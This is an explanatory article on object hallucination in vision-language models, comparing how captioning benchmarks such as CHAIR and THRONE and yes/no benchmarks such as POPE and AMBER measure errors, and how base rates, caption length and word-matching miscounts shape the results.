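# Generative versus discriminative hallucination in vision-language models

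## Two ways of asking a model what is in an image

A vision-language model is a language model that takes an image and text as input and replies in text. Two common ways to ask it what an image contains are to request a description and to ask whether a named object is there. The replies do not always agree. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, show an example from LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023. When asked to describe an image in detail, LLaVA-1.5 mentioned a "clock mounted on the wall", although the image has no clock. When given the same image and asked "Is there a clock in the image?", it answered "No".

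Other researchers have also found differences between a model's descriptions and its direct answers. *THRONE*, a benchmark paper by Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024), gives the example of a photograph of a fruit shop that sells only bananas. The model's description added apples and oranges, yet the model answered "No" when asked directly about either fruit. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) describes a living-room caption that included a nonexistent dining table and potted plant, and notes that short yes/no answers tend to be more accurate than long descriptions.

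A model can also leave an absent object out of its description but then say the object is there when asked about it. Kaul and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 a picture of a man hanging washing on the back of a car. The picture has no traffic light, and the model's one-sentence description did not mention one. When asked whether there was a traffic light, the model answered "Yes" and added that the man was standing near it.

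### How the model writes a caption and how it answers a question

Most of these models have three parts, which Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, set out clearly. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors, one for each small patch. A projector, which is a much smaller network, converts each of those vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted patches and the text of the request as a single sequence, with the patches handled "exactly as if they were token embeddings". (A token is a word or a piece of a word, and its embedding is the vector that stands for it.)

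*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes LLaVA-1.5, whose encoder is CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions. The projector has two layers, and the language model is Vicuna, a chat model. The encoder turns an image into 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. In the version that *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes, the projector expands each vector to 5,120 numbers. This design is still in use. Lee and colleagues attached an image encoder to a language model of 743 billion parameters with a projector of 50 million, and trained only the projector. Developers of most current systems instead train the encoder and the language model together on images and text.

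The language model writes one token at a time. At step *t* it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

*p*(yₜ | v, q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here v is the image, q is the instruction, and y₁ to yₜ₋₁ are the tokens the model has already written. The system picks a token, either the most likely one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the model produces an end marker. So when LLaVA-1.5 wrote "clock", the choice depended on the image, the instruction and every earlier word of the caption. Text alone can make a word likely, whatever the image shows, an effect usually called the language prior. This effect may well grow as a caption lengthens, since a Princeton group found that invented objects tend to come late (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*).

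A presence question is a yes/no question of the form "Is there a clock in the image?" The model processes it with the same network and image vectors it uses for captioning, but the word "clock" has a different role. In a caption, "clock" is one of many possible next words, and the model can write a good description without mentioning clocks. In a presence question, the word is part of the input q, and the answer depends on how *p*("Yes" | v, q) compares with *p*("No" | v, q) at the first step, before the model has generated any words. The model may go on to write a whole sentence, as it did about the traffic light, but the first word normally determines the answer.

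In *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Alvi, Shuvo and colleagues (2026) measured how widely LLaVA-1.5 spread its probability over the vocabulary, on a scale from 0, where one token has all the probability, to 1, where all tokens are equally likely. At the steps where the model chose a short answer, the middle 80% of values lay between 0.008 and 0.059. In long captions, about 72% of the steps lay above that range. Writing a caption thus involves a long run of fairly open choices, while a yes/no answer is usually one confident choice, though it can still be wrong.

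The two kinds of reply also come from partly different training examples. The original LLaVA tended to answer "Yes" to yes/no questions, which Liu and colleagues attributed to a lack of such questions in its training data. For LLaVA-1.5, they added collections of short questions and answers, marked with a fixed instruction to answer in "a single word or phrase". The examples of long descriptions came from other material. A caption and an answer may therefore disagree because training rewarded different habits in each, so a disagreement is not necessarily evidence about what the model perceives.

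### Two kinds of error and how researchers count them

A caption hallucination occurs when a model describes an image in free form and says it contains an object that is absent. A yes/no hallucination occurs when a model answers "Yes" to a question about whether an absent object is present. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) call the two tasks generative and discriminative in *AMBER*, a benchmark that tests both. Kaul and colleagues call the two kinds of hallucination Type I and Type II.

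The first definition includes the words "states as present" because a caption can mention an object without claiming that it is in the picture. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (Hsu, Kirtane and Huang, 2026) gives the example of "a bench for people to sit on", which mentions people but doesn't claim that any are there. The paper separates such mentions from real claims in the captions of five models. Of the objects that LLaVA-1.5 claimed were present, 28.2% were absent, compared with between 5.7% and 8.9% for four newer models. LLaVA-1.5 was still the main test model for Alvi and colleagues in November 2026, so a good deal of recent evidence comes from a model that hallucinates objects far more often than newer ones do.

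The standard measure for captions is CHAIR, which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. It works on COCO, a public collection of photographs with labels for 80 kinds of everyday object. A program searches each caption for those 80 objects, using a list of synonyms so that "player" counts as a person, and checks each one against the labels and against captions that people wrote for the same photograph. Two figures come out:

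- CHAIR_I = absent objects mentioned ÷ all objects mentioned
- CHAIR_S = captions with at least one absent object ÷ all captions

One of their examples is the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", for a photograph without a bench. The bench is one of three objects mentioned, so the caption's CHAIR_I is 1/3, and the caption counts as a full failure towards CHAIR_S. Over many captions, CHAIR_S is usually much higher than CHAIR_I because a single absent object makes the whole caption a failure. If a caption mentions ten objects and each has an independent 5% chance of being absent, about 40% of captions will contain at least one error. For LLaVA-1.5, Alvi and colleagues measured a CHAIR_I of 15.3% and a CHAIR_S of 53%.

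CHAIR ignores real objects that a caption leaves out. Recall, which Wang and colleagues report as coverage, accounts for them by measuring the share of objects in the image that the caption mentions. Precision is the share of mentioned objects that are in the image, which equals 1 − CHAIR_I when objects are counted the same way. A very short caption can have perfect precision and poor recall.

For presence questions the usual benchmark is POPE, from Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. They took 500 COCO photographs with more than three labelled objects each and wrote six questions for every photograph, three about present objects and three about absent ones. The absent objects come from one of three methods of selection:

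- random: any object that is not in the image
- popular: the objects that are most frequent in the whole collection but missing from this image
- adversarial: the objects that most often appear together with what is in this image, but are missing from it

The adversarial questions are meant to be the hardest, because a model shown a kitchen with neither a microwave nor a surfboard is more likely to wrongly report the microwave.

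Precision and recall also apply to POPE, with a "Yes" answer taking the place of a mention. Precision is the share of "Yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of present objects to which the model says "Yes". The benchmark's main score, F1, is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). A model can get a respectable F1 while ignoring the image. If it always answers "Yes", its precision is 50% and its recall is 100%, which gives an F1 of 66.7%. Li and colleagues found that a real model, MultiModal-GPT, had exactly those scores on the popular and adversarial questions. The tendency to answer "Yes" whatever the image shows is called yes bias, and it is the reason to read F1 alongside the share of "Yes" answers.

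Precision and recall mean different things in AMBER and POPE. For AMBER, Wang and colleagues compute them on the questions whose true answer is "No", so LLaVA-1.5's recall of 71.5% on presence questions means that the model rejected 71.5% of the absent objects. On POPE, the same score would mean that it recognised 71.5% of the objects that were present.

### One image through both measures

In an invented example, the labelled objects in a photograph of a kitchen are a person, an oven, a refrigerator, a sink and a cup. A model describes the photograph like this: "A man stands in a kitchen beside an oven and a refrigerator. There is a bowl on the counter, and a clock hangs on the wall above the sink."

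The caption mentions six of COCO's 80 objects (person, oven, refrigerator, bowl, clock, sink), but the bowl and the clock are not in the image. CHAIR_I is therefore 2/6, or 33%, and the caption counts as a failure towards CHAIR_S. Precision is 4/6, or 67%. Recall is 4/5, or 80%, because the caption omits the cup.

The same model then gets six adversarial POPE questions. It correctly answers "Yes" for the person, the sink and the cup. For the absent objects, it answers "Yes" for a microwave and a bowl and "No" for a bottle. Three of its five "Yes" answers are right, so precision is 60%. Recall is 100% and F1 is 75%.

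The clock appears nowhere in the second set of results. POPE selects its absent objects from the statistics of the collection, without regard to what the model wrote, and it happened not to select a clock. The bowl is in both sets only by luck. For this reason a CHAIR score and a POPE score for the same model, even on the same photographs, cannot show how often the model contradicts itself. To learn that, someone has to take the objects from the model's own caption and ask about each of them, a procedure called self-asking. Suppose that someone does so here, and that the model answers "No" to the clock. The four absent objects then fall into four different places:

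| The object is absent, and… | …the model answers "Yes" when asked | …the model answers "No" when asked |
|---|---|---|
| **the caption states it as present** | Affirmed hallucination (the bowl): wrong both times | Denied hallucination (the clock): caption wrong, answer right |
| **the caption leaves it out** | Yes/no hallucination alone (the microwave): caption right, answer wrong | No hallucination (the bottle): right both times |

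The clock and the microwave are the inconsistent cases. The bowl is a reminder that a model can be entirely consistent and wrong.

The inconsistency about the clock is stronger than the one about the microwave. The model says there is a clock and then denies it, and both statements cannot be true. Its replies about the microwave do not strictly contradict each other, because a caption is a summary and can leave out objects that are present. For example, the caption omits the cup, which is in the photograph and which the model confirms when asked. The "Yes" to the microwave is therefore an error, but a weaker sign that the two replies rest on different information.

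When a model mentions a clock in its caption and then correctly denies that there is one, the denial doesn't establish that the model perceived the clock's absence. A model that tends to answer "No" would have denied the clock whatever the image showed, so the answer could be just a different guess prompted by a different question. But the image vectors were the same both times, and the model may have had the information all along and failed to use it while writing the caption. Chen and colleagues, who reported the clock example, take roughly this view, and suggest that naming the object in a question weakens the influence of the language prior.

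## Do models that answer well also describe well?

If captions and yes/no answers draw on the same ability to see what is in an image, the models that answer most accurately should also write the most accurate captions. One way to test this is to score many models on both tasks and compare the two rankings. The usual statistic is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For *n* models without ties,

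ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Two studies from the field's early years scored enough models for such a comparison. One gives a correlation of 0.2 and the other a correlation of about 0.8.

### Two sets of rankings

The low figure comes from THRONE, the 2024 benchmark. Kaul and colleagues asked 11 open models, each built on a language model of about 7 billion parameters, to describe 5,000 COCO photographs in detail. They then gave each caption to FLAN-T5, a family of small language models, and asked whether the text implied that a given object was in the picture, whereas CHAIR searches captions for words. They did this for all 80 COCO categories, making 400,000 judgements per model. Three sizes of FLAN-T5 each answered three wordings of the question, and a judgement counted only if all nine replies agreed.

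They then worked out precision and recall for each category, averaged them over the categories and combined them in a score called F0.5:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)

Hallucinations lower precision, which F0.5 weights more heavily than F1 does. The rank correlation between the models' F0.5 and their POPE scores was 0.2. It rose to 0.4 with a version of POPE that has questions about every category in every image.

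In AMBER, which is a year older, Wang and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 vision model. They chose 1,004 photographs that models were unlikely to have seen in training and labelled 337 kinds of object in them. Each model described every photograph and answered 14,216 yes/no questions, 4,924 of them about whether an object was present and the rest about attributes and relations. For the presence questions, annotators picked absent objects that they expected a model to hallucinate, so the right answer is always "No".

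| Model | Caption CHAIR (%, lower is better) | Coverage (%) | F1, all yes/no questions | F1, presence questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 4.6 | 67.1 | 87.4 | 94.5 |
| Qwen-VL | 5.5 | 49.4 | 84.9 | 91.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 8.8 | 52.2 | 81.7 | 89.0 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 10.6 | 52.0 | 78.5 | 89.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7.8 | 51.0 | 74.7 | 83.3 |
| CogVLM | 5.6 | 57.2 | 72.3 | 84.5 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 13.6 | 63.0 | 64.7 | 80.0 |
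| LLaVA | 11.5 | 51.0 | 32.7 | 8.4 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 21.6 | 50.1 | 18.9 | 17.2 |

Wang and colleagues did not report a rank correlation, but their scores are enough to calculate one. For caption CHAIR and F1 on all questions, Σd² is 20, so ρ = 1 − 120/720 = 0.83. For F1 on presence questions alone, Σd² is 24 and ρ is 0.80.

### Why the correlations differ

Some of the difference may be chance, since the samples are only 11 and nine models. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of roughly −0.45 to 0.7 for the 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.96 for the 0.83. These intervals overlap, and they are probably too narrow because several of the models share components and training data.

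The correlation also depends on how much the models vary in quality. AMBER's models range from mPLUG-Owl, which answered "Yes" for about 90% of the absent objects, to GPT-4V. In THRONE, ten of the 11 models scored between 66.7 and 77.5, and only Otter-Image scored far lower. Small differences can easily reorder models that are so close together. Without the three AMBER models that have the lowest combined scores (mPLUG-Owl, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4), the correlation drops from 0.83 to 0.49. Among the four models in the middle, the ranking on one task is nearly the reverse of the ranking on the other, and CogVLM has both the fewest caption errors and the lowest F1. The high correlation therefore comes largely from a few models that are bad at both tasks and two, GPT-4V and Qwen-VL, that are good at both.

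The caption scores also measure different things, because THRONE's F0.5 includes recall and CHAIR does not. Qwen-VL has the second-lowest CHAIR in the table but the lowest coverage. MiniGPT-4 hallucinates a good deal but mentions more of the real objects than any model except GPT-4V. Rescoring AMBER's captions with THRONE's formula, using 1 − CHAIR as precision and coverage as recall, lowers the correlation with F1 on all questions to about 0.55. The conversion is rough, but it suggests that the two studies disagree less than their headline figures do. A weak or moderate positive correlation would be compatible with both.

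### Older and newer models

The abstract of THRONE makes a stronger claim, that the two kinds of hallucination are "often anti-correlated", but correlations of 0.2 and 0.4 are low and positive, not negative. The claim is based on three pairs of models, each an older model and its successor. Kaul and colleagues observed that the successors generally did better on POPE and slightly worse on THRONE. The table gives the caption scores for what appear, from the names, to be these pairs. It includes their results on Objects365, a dataset that has more kinds of object and that none of these models trained on.

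| Older → newer model | COCO, F0.5 averaged over categories | COCO, F0.5 over all judgements together | Objects365, F0.5 averaged over categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter-v2 → v2.1 | 68.7 → 68.1 | 65.3 → 65.5 | 42.8 → 42.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 → MiniGPT-v2 | 75.5 → 75.2 | 76.1 → 76.2 | 44.9 → 46.8 |
| LLaVA-1.3 → LLaVA-1.5 | 76.5 → 66.8 | 76.9 → 66.6 | 45.9 → 48.4 |

Two of the three declines are smaller than one point, and they become tiny gains when the judgements are pooled instead of averaged by category. No pair declines on Objects365. The third decline is in LLaVA's caption score on COCO, which fell by almost ten points while its POPE F1 rose from 73.0 to 86.1. Caption length does not explain the fall, since the median was similar for the older model (532 characters) and the newer one (509).

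The claim that the two scores are "often anti-correlated" has weak support, however, because it rests on one model family and one set of images. LLaVA-1.5 is also unusual in this study. It ranks ninth of 11 on COCO captions but second on Objects365, a much larger change in rank than any other model's. Its predecessor is a poor baseline for the yes/no task, because correcting the early LLaVA models' bias toward answering "yes" raises F1 whether or not visual recognition improves. In AMBER, both scores improved from the original LLaVA to LLaVA-1.5 and from mPLUG-Owl to mPLUG-Owl2.

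A more modest claim holds up better: an improvement on one task need not carry over to the other. Wang and colleagues also compared versions of the same model that differed in only one respect, and in each case the two scores moved in opposite directions:

- When MiniGPT-4's language model grew from 7 to 13 billion parameters, F1 rose from 64.7 to 66.7 but CHAIR worsened from 13.6% to 14.3%.
- The same change in LLaVA-1.5 improved CHAIR from 7.8% to 7.0% and lowered F1 from 74.7 to 73.1.
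- A further stage of training on instructions and conversations improved MiniGPT-v2's CHAIR from 35.0% to 32.8%, while F1 fell from 16.6 to 10.8.

Most of these differences are small, and changing model size has no consistent effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that MiniGPT-v2's earlier training stage used academic datasets with short, structured answers, which suit yes/no questions, while the later material favoured open-ended writing.

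Kaul and colleagues improved LLaVA-1.5's captions much more than its yes/no answers. They retrained the model on examples that began with a list of objects marked as present or absent, and had it write such a list before each reply. With labels from two image collections, its caption score on COCO rose from 66.8 to 84.1, while its F1 score on POPE's yes/no questions rose only from 86.1 to 86.7.

Training can also make a model worse at both answering and describing. Chen and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on between 2,500 and 10,000 detailed captions written by Qwen3-VL-8B, a stronger open model. The retrained versions did worse than the original on POPE and hallucinated more in AMBER's captions, and adding examples made the results worse. Chen and colleagues attribute this to details in the captions that LLaVA-1.5 could not make out, which taught it to guess. If they are right, a model that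 learns to guess from captions can also guess when it answers questions.

### Which task produces more errors?

Wang and colleagues also remark that models tend to hallucinate more when answering questions than when describing. Their figures for LLaVA-1.5 seem to support this. Of the objects in its captions, 7.8% were absent, whereas it said "Yes" to 28.5% of the absent objects it was asked about. But these percentages have different denominators. The first is a share of the objects the model chose to mention, which will include many large and obvious ones, while the second is a share of objects that annotators selected because they expected models to get them wrong.

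Counting the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object gives the opposite result. LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated in 36.4% of its captions but got only 28.5% of presence questions wrong. The gap is larger for GPT-4V, at 30.7% of captions and 10.4% of questions. Neither comparison is fair, because a caption gives the model several chances to make a mistake and a question gives it one.

AMBER's overall yes/no score is also hard to compare with its caption score, because it includes questions about attributes and relations, while the caption score covers only objects. LLaVA-1.5 had an F1 of 83.3 on presence questions but only 64.6 on attributes and 65.6 on relations, so the harder questions lower its yes/no score without affecting its caption score. To find out which task produces more errors, a researcher would have to test the same objects in both.

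### Newer models and longer captions

More recent models answer presence questions somewhat better than LLaVA-1.5 does. Chen and colleagues give a POPE F1 of 88.9 for Qwen3-VL-8B, against 85.9 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. Whether its captions are better is harder to say. Wang and Lai (2026), in *CLOSE*, had four models describe the same 500 COCO images in detail, with a limit of 512 tokens:

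| Model | Mean caption length (tokens) | CHAIR_I (%) | CHAIR_S (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 118 | 14.0 | 50.0 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 188 | 7.6 | 34.4 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 402 | 9.5 | 57.8 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 437 | 11.0 | 58.0 | 79.5 |

Qwen3-VL has a lower CHAIR_I than LLaVA-1.5 but a higher CHAIR_S, because its captions are over three times as long. Its longer captions do not have higher coverage of COCO's 80 categories. On AMBER, however, which has a much larger vocabulary, Qwen3-VL covered 74.5% of the labelled objects and LLaVA-1.5 covered 51.7%.

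Even the lower CHAIR_I is partly an effect of length, because CHAIR_I counts repeated mentions and a long caption can mention the same real objects many times. When Wang and Lai counted each object only once per caption, the advantage disappeared. Of the 1,663 objects that LLaVA-1.5 mentioned, 431 (26%) were absent from the image, compared with 440 of 1,652 (27%) for Qwen3-VL.

Qwen3-VL's captions again do better than LLaVA-1.5's when the counting errors are removed. The CHAIR program sometimes counts words that do not refer to an object, such as "orange" used as a colour, and this happened far more often in Qwen3-VL's captions. Without these errors, the absent share is about 21% for Qwen3-VL and 26% for LLaVA-1.5, and CHAIR_S is 46.0% and 49.4%. The newer model therefore appears better at both tasks, but its captions have improved by less than the official CHAIR_I suggests.

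Qwen3-VL does much better in other measurements. *HaloProbe* (2026) used the same request for a detailed description and also scored 500 COCO images. Wang and Lai quote its CHAIR_S for the unmodified Qwen3-VL as 24.8%, less than half their own figure. *HaloProbe*'s result for LLaVA-1.5, however, is 51.6%, close to theirs. A different limit on caption length could produce this gap, though the images also differed. Either way, a ranking of models by CHAIR_S depends heavily on the settings.

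Fuller replies can contain more errors, even from much stronger models than these. In *Trust but Verify*, Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues asked 12 models, including GPT-4o, 10,600 open-ended questions about photographs. They scored helpfulness as the share of the reference answer that a reply contained, and truthfulness as the share of the reply's statements that agreed with a detailed human description or with the image. GPT-4o was the most helpful, at 57.9 against 50.5 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but LLaVA-1.5-7B was the most truthful. GPT-4o scored 1.0 point lower than LLaVA-1.5-7B in truthfulness on specific questions, such as the colour of a bicycle, and 2.6 points lower on requests for a description.

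These gaps are small, given that the automatic score correlates only 0.57 with human judgements of truthfulness. The study also has no yes/no questions, so its correlation of 0.1 between helpfulness and truthfulness is not comparable with THRONE's 0.2. It does suggest that a model can recognise more in an image and still get a larger share of its statements wrong, because it attempts more of them.

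There appear to be no published results for a 2026 frontier model on both captions and presence questions. Research that uses both tasks still relies on smaller open models. For example, *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) ran both halves of AMBER on models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, including LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3.

### What a comparison between models cannot show

A model's CHAIR and POPE scores do not show how often it contradicts itself, as in the kitchen example, and comparing more models does not help. CHAIR and POPE can rank the models identically whether the models, when asked, would confirm or deny the objects they invented.

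A low correlation between caption and question scores is also weak evidence that models contradict themselves. A model that writes short, cautious captions can rank near the top for captions and near the bottom for questions without ever saying that an object it mentioned is absent.

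## How much of the disagreement comes from the measures

Kaul and colleagues collected enough data to compare errors on the same objects in both tasks, although they did not present it that way. They asked all 11 of their models about every one of COCO's 80 categories in every photograph, which gives a full counterpart to their caption scores. They also rescored the captions on only the photographs and objects that POPE would select. These are the four results for LLaVA-1.5, with a last column calculated from the other figures:

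| Objects checked | Task | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Absent objects wrongly reported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE's selection | Captions | 81.5 | 64.4 | 15 |
| POPE's selection | Questions | 81.9 | 90.8 | 20 |
| All 80 categories | Captions | 68.1 | 61.0 | 1.1 |
| All 80 categories | Questions | 58.7 | 85.7 | 2.3 |

Whether the answers or the captions are more precise depends on which objects are checked. Comparisons usually score the answers on POPE's questions and the captions on all 80 categories, which gives the answers a precision of 81.9% and the captions 68.1%. That lead disappears when both tasks cover POPE's objects, and the captions are more precise by nine points when both cover all 80 categories. The answers have much higher recall in both cases, because a caption leaves out many objects that the model would confirm if asked.

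### Base rates

Precision depends on how many of the questions are about present objects, as well as on how often the model errs. Let π be that share, R the recall, and f the share of absent objects to which the model says "Yes". Correct "Yes" answers then make up Rπ of all the replies and false ones make up f(1 − π), so precision is

P = Rπ ÷ (Rπ + f(1 − π))

and solving for f gives

f = R × (1 − P)/P × π/(1 − π)

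In POPE, half the objects are present, so the last factor is 1 and f = 0.908 × 0.181/0.819, or 20%. COCO photographs have 2.9 of the 80 labels on average, according to *Adapting Dense Vision-Language Relationships for Multi-label Classification with Partial Label* (2026), so in the exhaustive test the last factor is 2.9/77.1, or 0.038, and f = 0.857 × 0.413/0.587 × 0.038, or 2.3%. This assumes that precision and recall are calculated from all the answers pooled together. Kaul and colleagues define both pooled and category-averaged scores for captions but don't say which they report for the exhaustive questions.

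For a hundred photographs, there are 8,000 exhaustive questions, about 290 on present objects and 7,710 on absent ones. LLaVA-1.5 correctly says "Yes" about 249 times and wrongly about 175 times, so 59% of its "Yes" answers are right. If it had wrongly said "Yes" to 20% of the questions on absent objects, as it does on POPE, it would have made more than 1,500 such errors and its precision would have been about 15%. The exhaustive questions are much easier on average, since most of them concern things like a surfboard in a kitchen. Precision still falls because there are about 27 absent objects for each present one.

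Kaul and colleagues conclude that POPE severely underestimates yes/no hallucination. This is true of the total number of false "Yes" answers if POPE uses only one of its three methods of selecting absent objects. One method covers three absent objects per photograph, which would yield about 60 false "Yes" answers per hundred photographs, a third of the 175. All three methods together cover up to nine absent objects and would yield up to 180, but some of those would be repeats, and POPE's photographs contain more objects than average. It is therefore unclear how much POPE misses in total. POPE's 20% is far too high as an estimate of how often the model is wrong about an arbitrary absent object.

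The full set does expose yes bias better. LLaVA-1.3, the predecessor of LLaVA-1.5, had an F1 of 73.0 on POPE but only 14.3 on the exhaustive questions. By the formula above, it answered "Yes" for about 34 absent objects in an average photograph.

F1 can also hide a change in hallucination, because it combines false "Yes" answers with missed objects. When Kaul and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5, its F1 on POPE barely moved. But precision rose to 89.8% while recall fell to 83.7%, which means that the model said "Yes" to just under 10% of questions about absent objects, down from 20%. In its captions, the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image, averaged over categories, fell from 30% to 14%. By these two measures, retraining reduced hallucination about equally in both tasks, although judging by F1, it helped only the captions. The improvement on the exhaustive questions was smaller,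 from 2.3% to 1.8%.

### Choosing harder absent objects

POPE's adversarial questions use objects that often appear together in photographs, without regard to what a particular photograph looks like. Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes "Good" Distractors for Object Hallucination Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models?*, looked for absent objects that would mislead models more often. They took 2,000 photographs from Objects365, which has 365 categories, and asked about six present and six absent objects in each. They chose the absent ones in three ways:

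- co-occurrence, as in POPE's adversarial questions
- similarity between the names of absent and present objects, as measured by CLIP's text encoder
- similarity between an absent object's name and the photograph itself, also measured by CLIP

The objects present were the same each time, so recall did not change. The table gives the results of the earlier formula for three of their six models.

| Model | Recall (%) | "Yes" to absent objects, co-occurrence (%) | "Yes" to absent objects, similar names (%) | "Yes" to absent objects, similar to the photograph (%) |
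|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next 8B | 77.0 | 17 | 24 | 31 |
| InternVL3 8B | 80.6 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 70.4 | 11 | 12 | 16 |

Harder questions make a model's answers look worse without changing its captions, which can shrink or reverse an apparent lead for the answers. A larger vocabulary has a similar effect. When Xie and colleagues let their methods choose from only a quarter of the absent categories, the models did better because fewer misleading objects were available. Benchmarks built on COCO's 80 categories will therefore tend to ask easier questions than those built on Objects365.

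Some of the extra errors may be mistakes in the labels, because an object that CLIP matches closely to a photograph is more likely than a random one to be present but unlabeled.

When Xie and colleagues combined all three sets, LLaVA-Next's precision fell to 54.5%. They attribute this to the variety of misleading objects, but the base rate of absent objects is probably a better explanation. If the combined set has 18 absent objects for every six present ones, as the method suggests, a precision of 54.5% means the model affirmed 21% of the absent objects, compared with 31% in the hardest set alone.

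### Prompts and caption length

Caption scores vary a good deal with the wording of the prompt. Li and colleagues gave the original LLaVA four prompts with nearly the same meaning. Its CHAIR_I was 10.5% for "Generate a short caption of the image" and 18.8% for "Provide a brief description of the image", with the other two in between. They also tried four wordings of POPE's presence question, such as "Can you see a…" in place of "Is there a…", and F1 stayed between 66.7 and 68.7. They took this as evidence that POPE is the more stable measure.

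The result is weak evidence of stability, because LLaVA said "Yes" to nearly everything. When half the objects are present, F1 can be written as

F1 = 2R ÷ (1 + R + f)

A model that always answers "Yes" has an F1 of 66.7. If it rejected one absent object in ten, its F1 would rise only to 69.0. LLaVA answered "Yes" to 95% of the random questions under the standard wording, so its F1 could hardly change. A better test would have used InstructBLIP, which answered "Yes" to 55% of them.

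The format of a question can matter a great deal. Xie and colleagues also gave their models a list of objects and asked which ones were in the photograph. With the co-occurrence set, this change raised the share of absent objects that Qwen2.5-VL reported from 11% to 31%. It made LLaVA-OneVision look more cautious, lowering that share from 19% to 8% and recall from 80% to 58%.

Other results from Li and colleagues show that much of the variation in caption scores comes from length. Each cell gives the figure for the "short caption" prompt first, then the "brief description" prompt.

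| Model | Average length | CHAIR_I (%) | CHAIR_S (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 64.3 → 90.7 | 10.5 → 18.8 | 32.7 → 62.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 35.8 → 98.5 | 14.8 → 30.2 | 25.4 → 76.8 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 11.6 → 45.7 | 11.1 → 18.2 | 15.0 → 36.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 24.7 → 116.2 | 6.7 → 9.2 | 9.5 → 31.5 |
| InstructBLIP | 8.5 → 7.5 | 2.6 → 2.5 | 3.7 → 3.4 |

Length is not the only cause, since MiniGPT-4 wrote the longest descriptions and still had a lower CHAIR_I than LLaVA's short captions. But it can change which task a model seems to do badly. When its captions were short, InstructBLIP seemed to describe images well and answer questions badly. Fewer than 3% of the objects in its captions were absent under either prompt, but it said "Yes" to 45% of the absent objects in the adversarial questions. When Kaul and colleagues asked InstructBLIP for detailed descriptions, the median length was 525 characters,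 and 29% of the objects it mentioned were absent. The two studies count objects differently, but that is unlikely to explain a tenfold increase.

Describing an image therefore looks safer than answering questions about it when captions are short, and tends to look riskier when they are long. Most recent studies ask for detailed descriptions, which probably widens the gap in favour of yes/no answers.

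### Words that are not objects

Because CHAIR only matches words, it can count an object that the caption never claims is there. In the description of the fruit shop, it counted a hallucinated person because of the words "customers" and "shoppers", although the text said only that the display would appeal to them. Kaul and colleagues had a person check 165 descriptions, most of them cases where CHAIR and their own language-model method disagreed. CHAIR was wrong in 23.3% of its judgements where the two disagreed, and both were wrong in 2.5% where they agreed. Weighting these figures by how often the methods disagree gives CHAIR an overall error rate of 8.8%:

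0.303 × 23.3% + 0.697 × 2.5% = 8.8%

The equivalent figure for their own method was 4.3%. They report a precision of 91% for CHAIR and 96% for the language models. Most of the remaining errors came from COCO's definitions, such as counting a computer monitor as a television.

The problem is worse in the captions of newer models. Wang and Lai reviewed the 440 hallucinations that CHAIR counted in Qwen3-VL-8B's descriptions of 500 photographs and found that 127 were miscounts. In 80 of these, the caption used "orange" as a colour. Another 44 were mostly word forms such as "seated" and "tied", which CHAIR counted as mentions of a chair and a tie. In LLaVA-1.5's shorter captions, only 9 of the 431 counted hallucinations were miscounts of this kind.

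Removing these miscounts still leaves many doubtful cases. Wang and Lai had Claude Opus 5.5 compare the other 313 with the photographs in two separate passes, without showing it the labels:

| Judgement | Number |
|---|---|
| Absent in both passes | 58 |
| Absent in one pass only | 41 |
| The word means something else in the caption | 114 |
| Borderline case for the category | 41 |
| Present but unlabelled | 33 |
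| Unclear, or some other disagreement | 26 |

Some words had another meaning, such as "vessel" in "vessel sink", which CHAIR had counted as a boat. Only 58 of the original 440 hallucinations, or 13%, were clearly real. They appeared in 54 of the 500 captions, or 11%, compared with the official CHAIR_S of 57.8%.

An AI judge can also make mistakes, but several checks suggest this one was fairly reliable. Its two passes agreed on 82% of the cases. The mix included 35 control objects known to be present but not marked as controls, and the judge called none of them absent in both passes. A second AI model agreed with the strict count on 54 of 60 cases.

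These results also change the comparison between older and newer models. With only the simplest miscounts removed, Qwen3-VL's absent share on COCO was five points lower than LLaVA-1.5's. On 100 AMBER photographs, where Wang and Lai had an AI model check each noun against the image, the share was 6.3% for Qwen3-VL and 13.4% for LLaVA-1.5. The newer model's lead is therefore larger than it appears under CHAIR. Hsu and colleagues' count of real claims also supports this conclusion.

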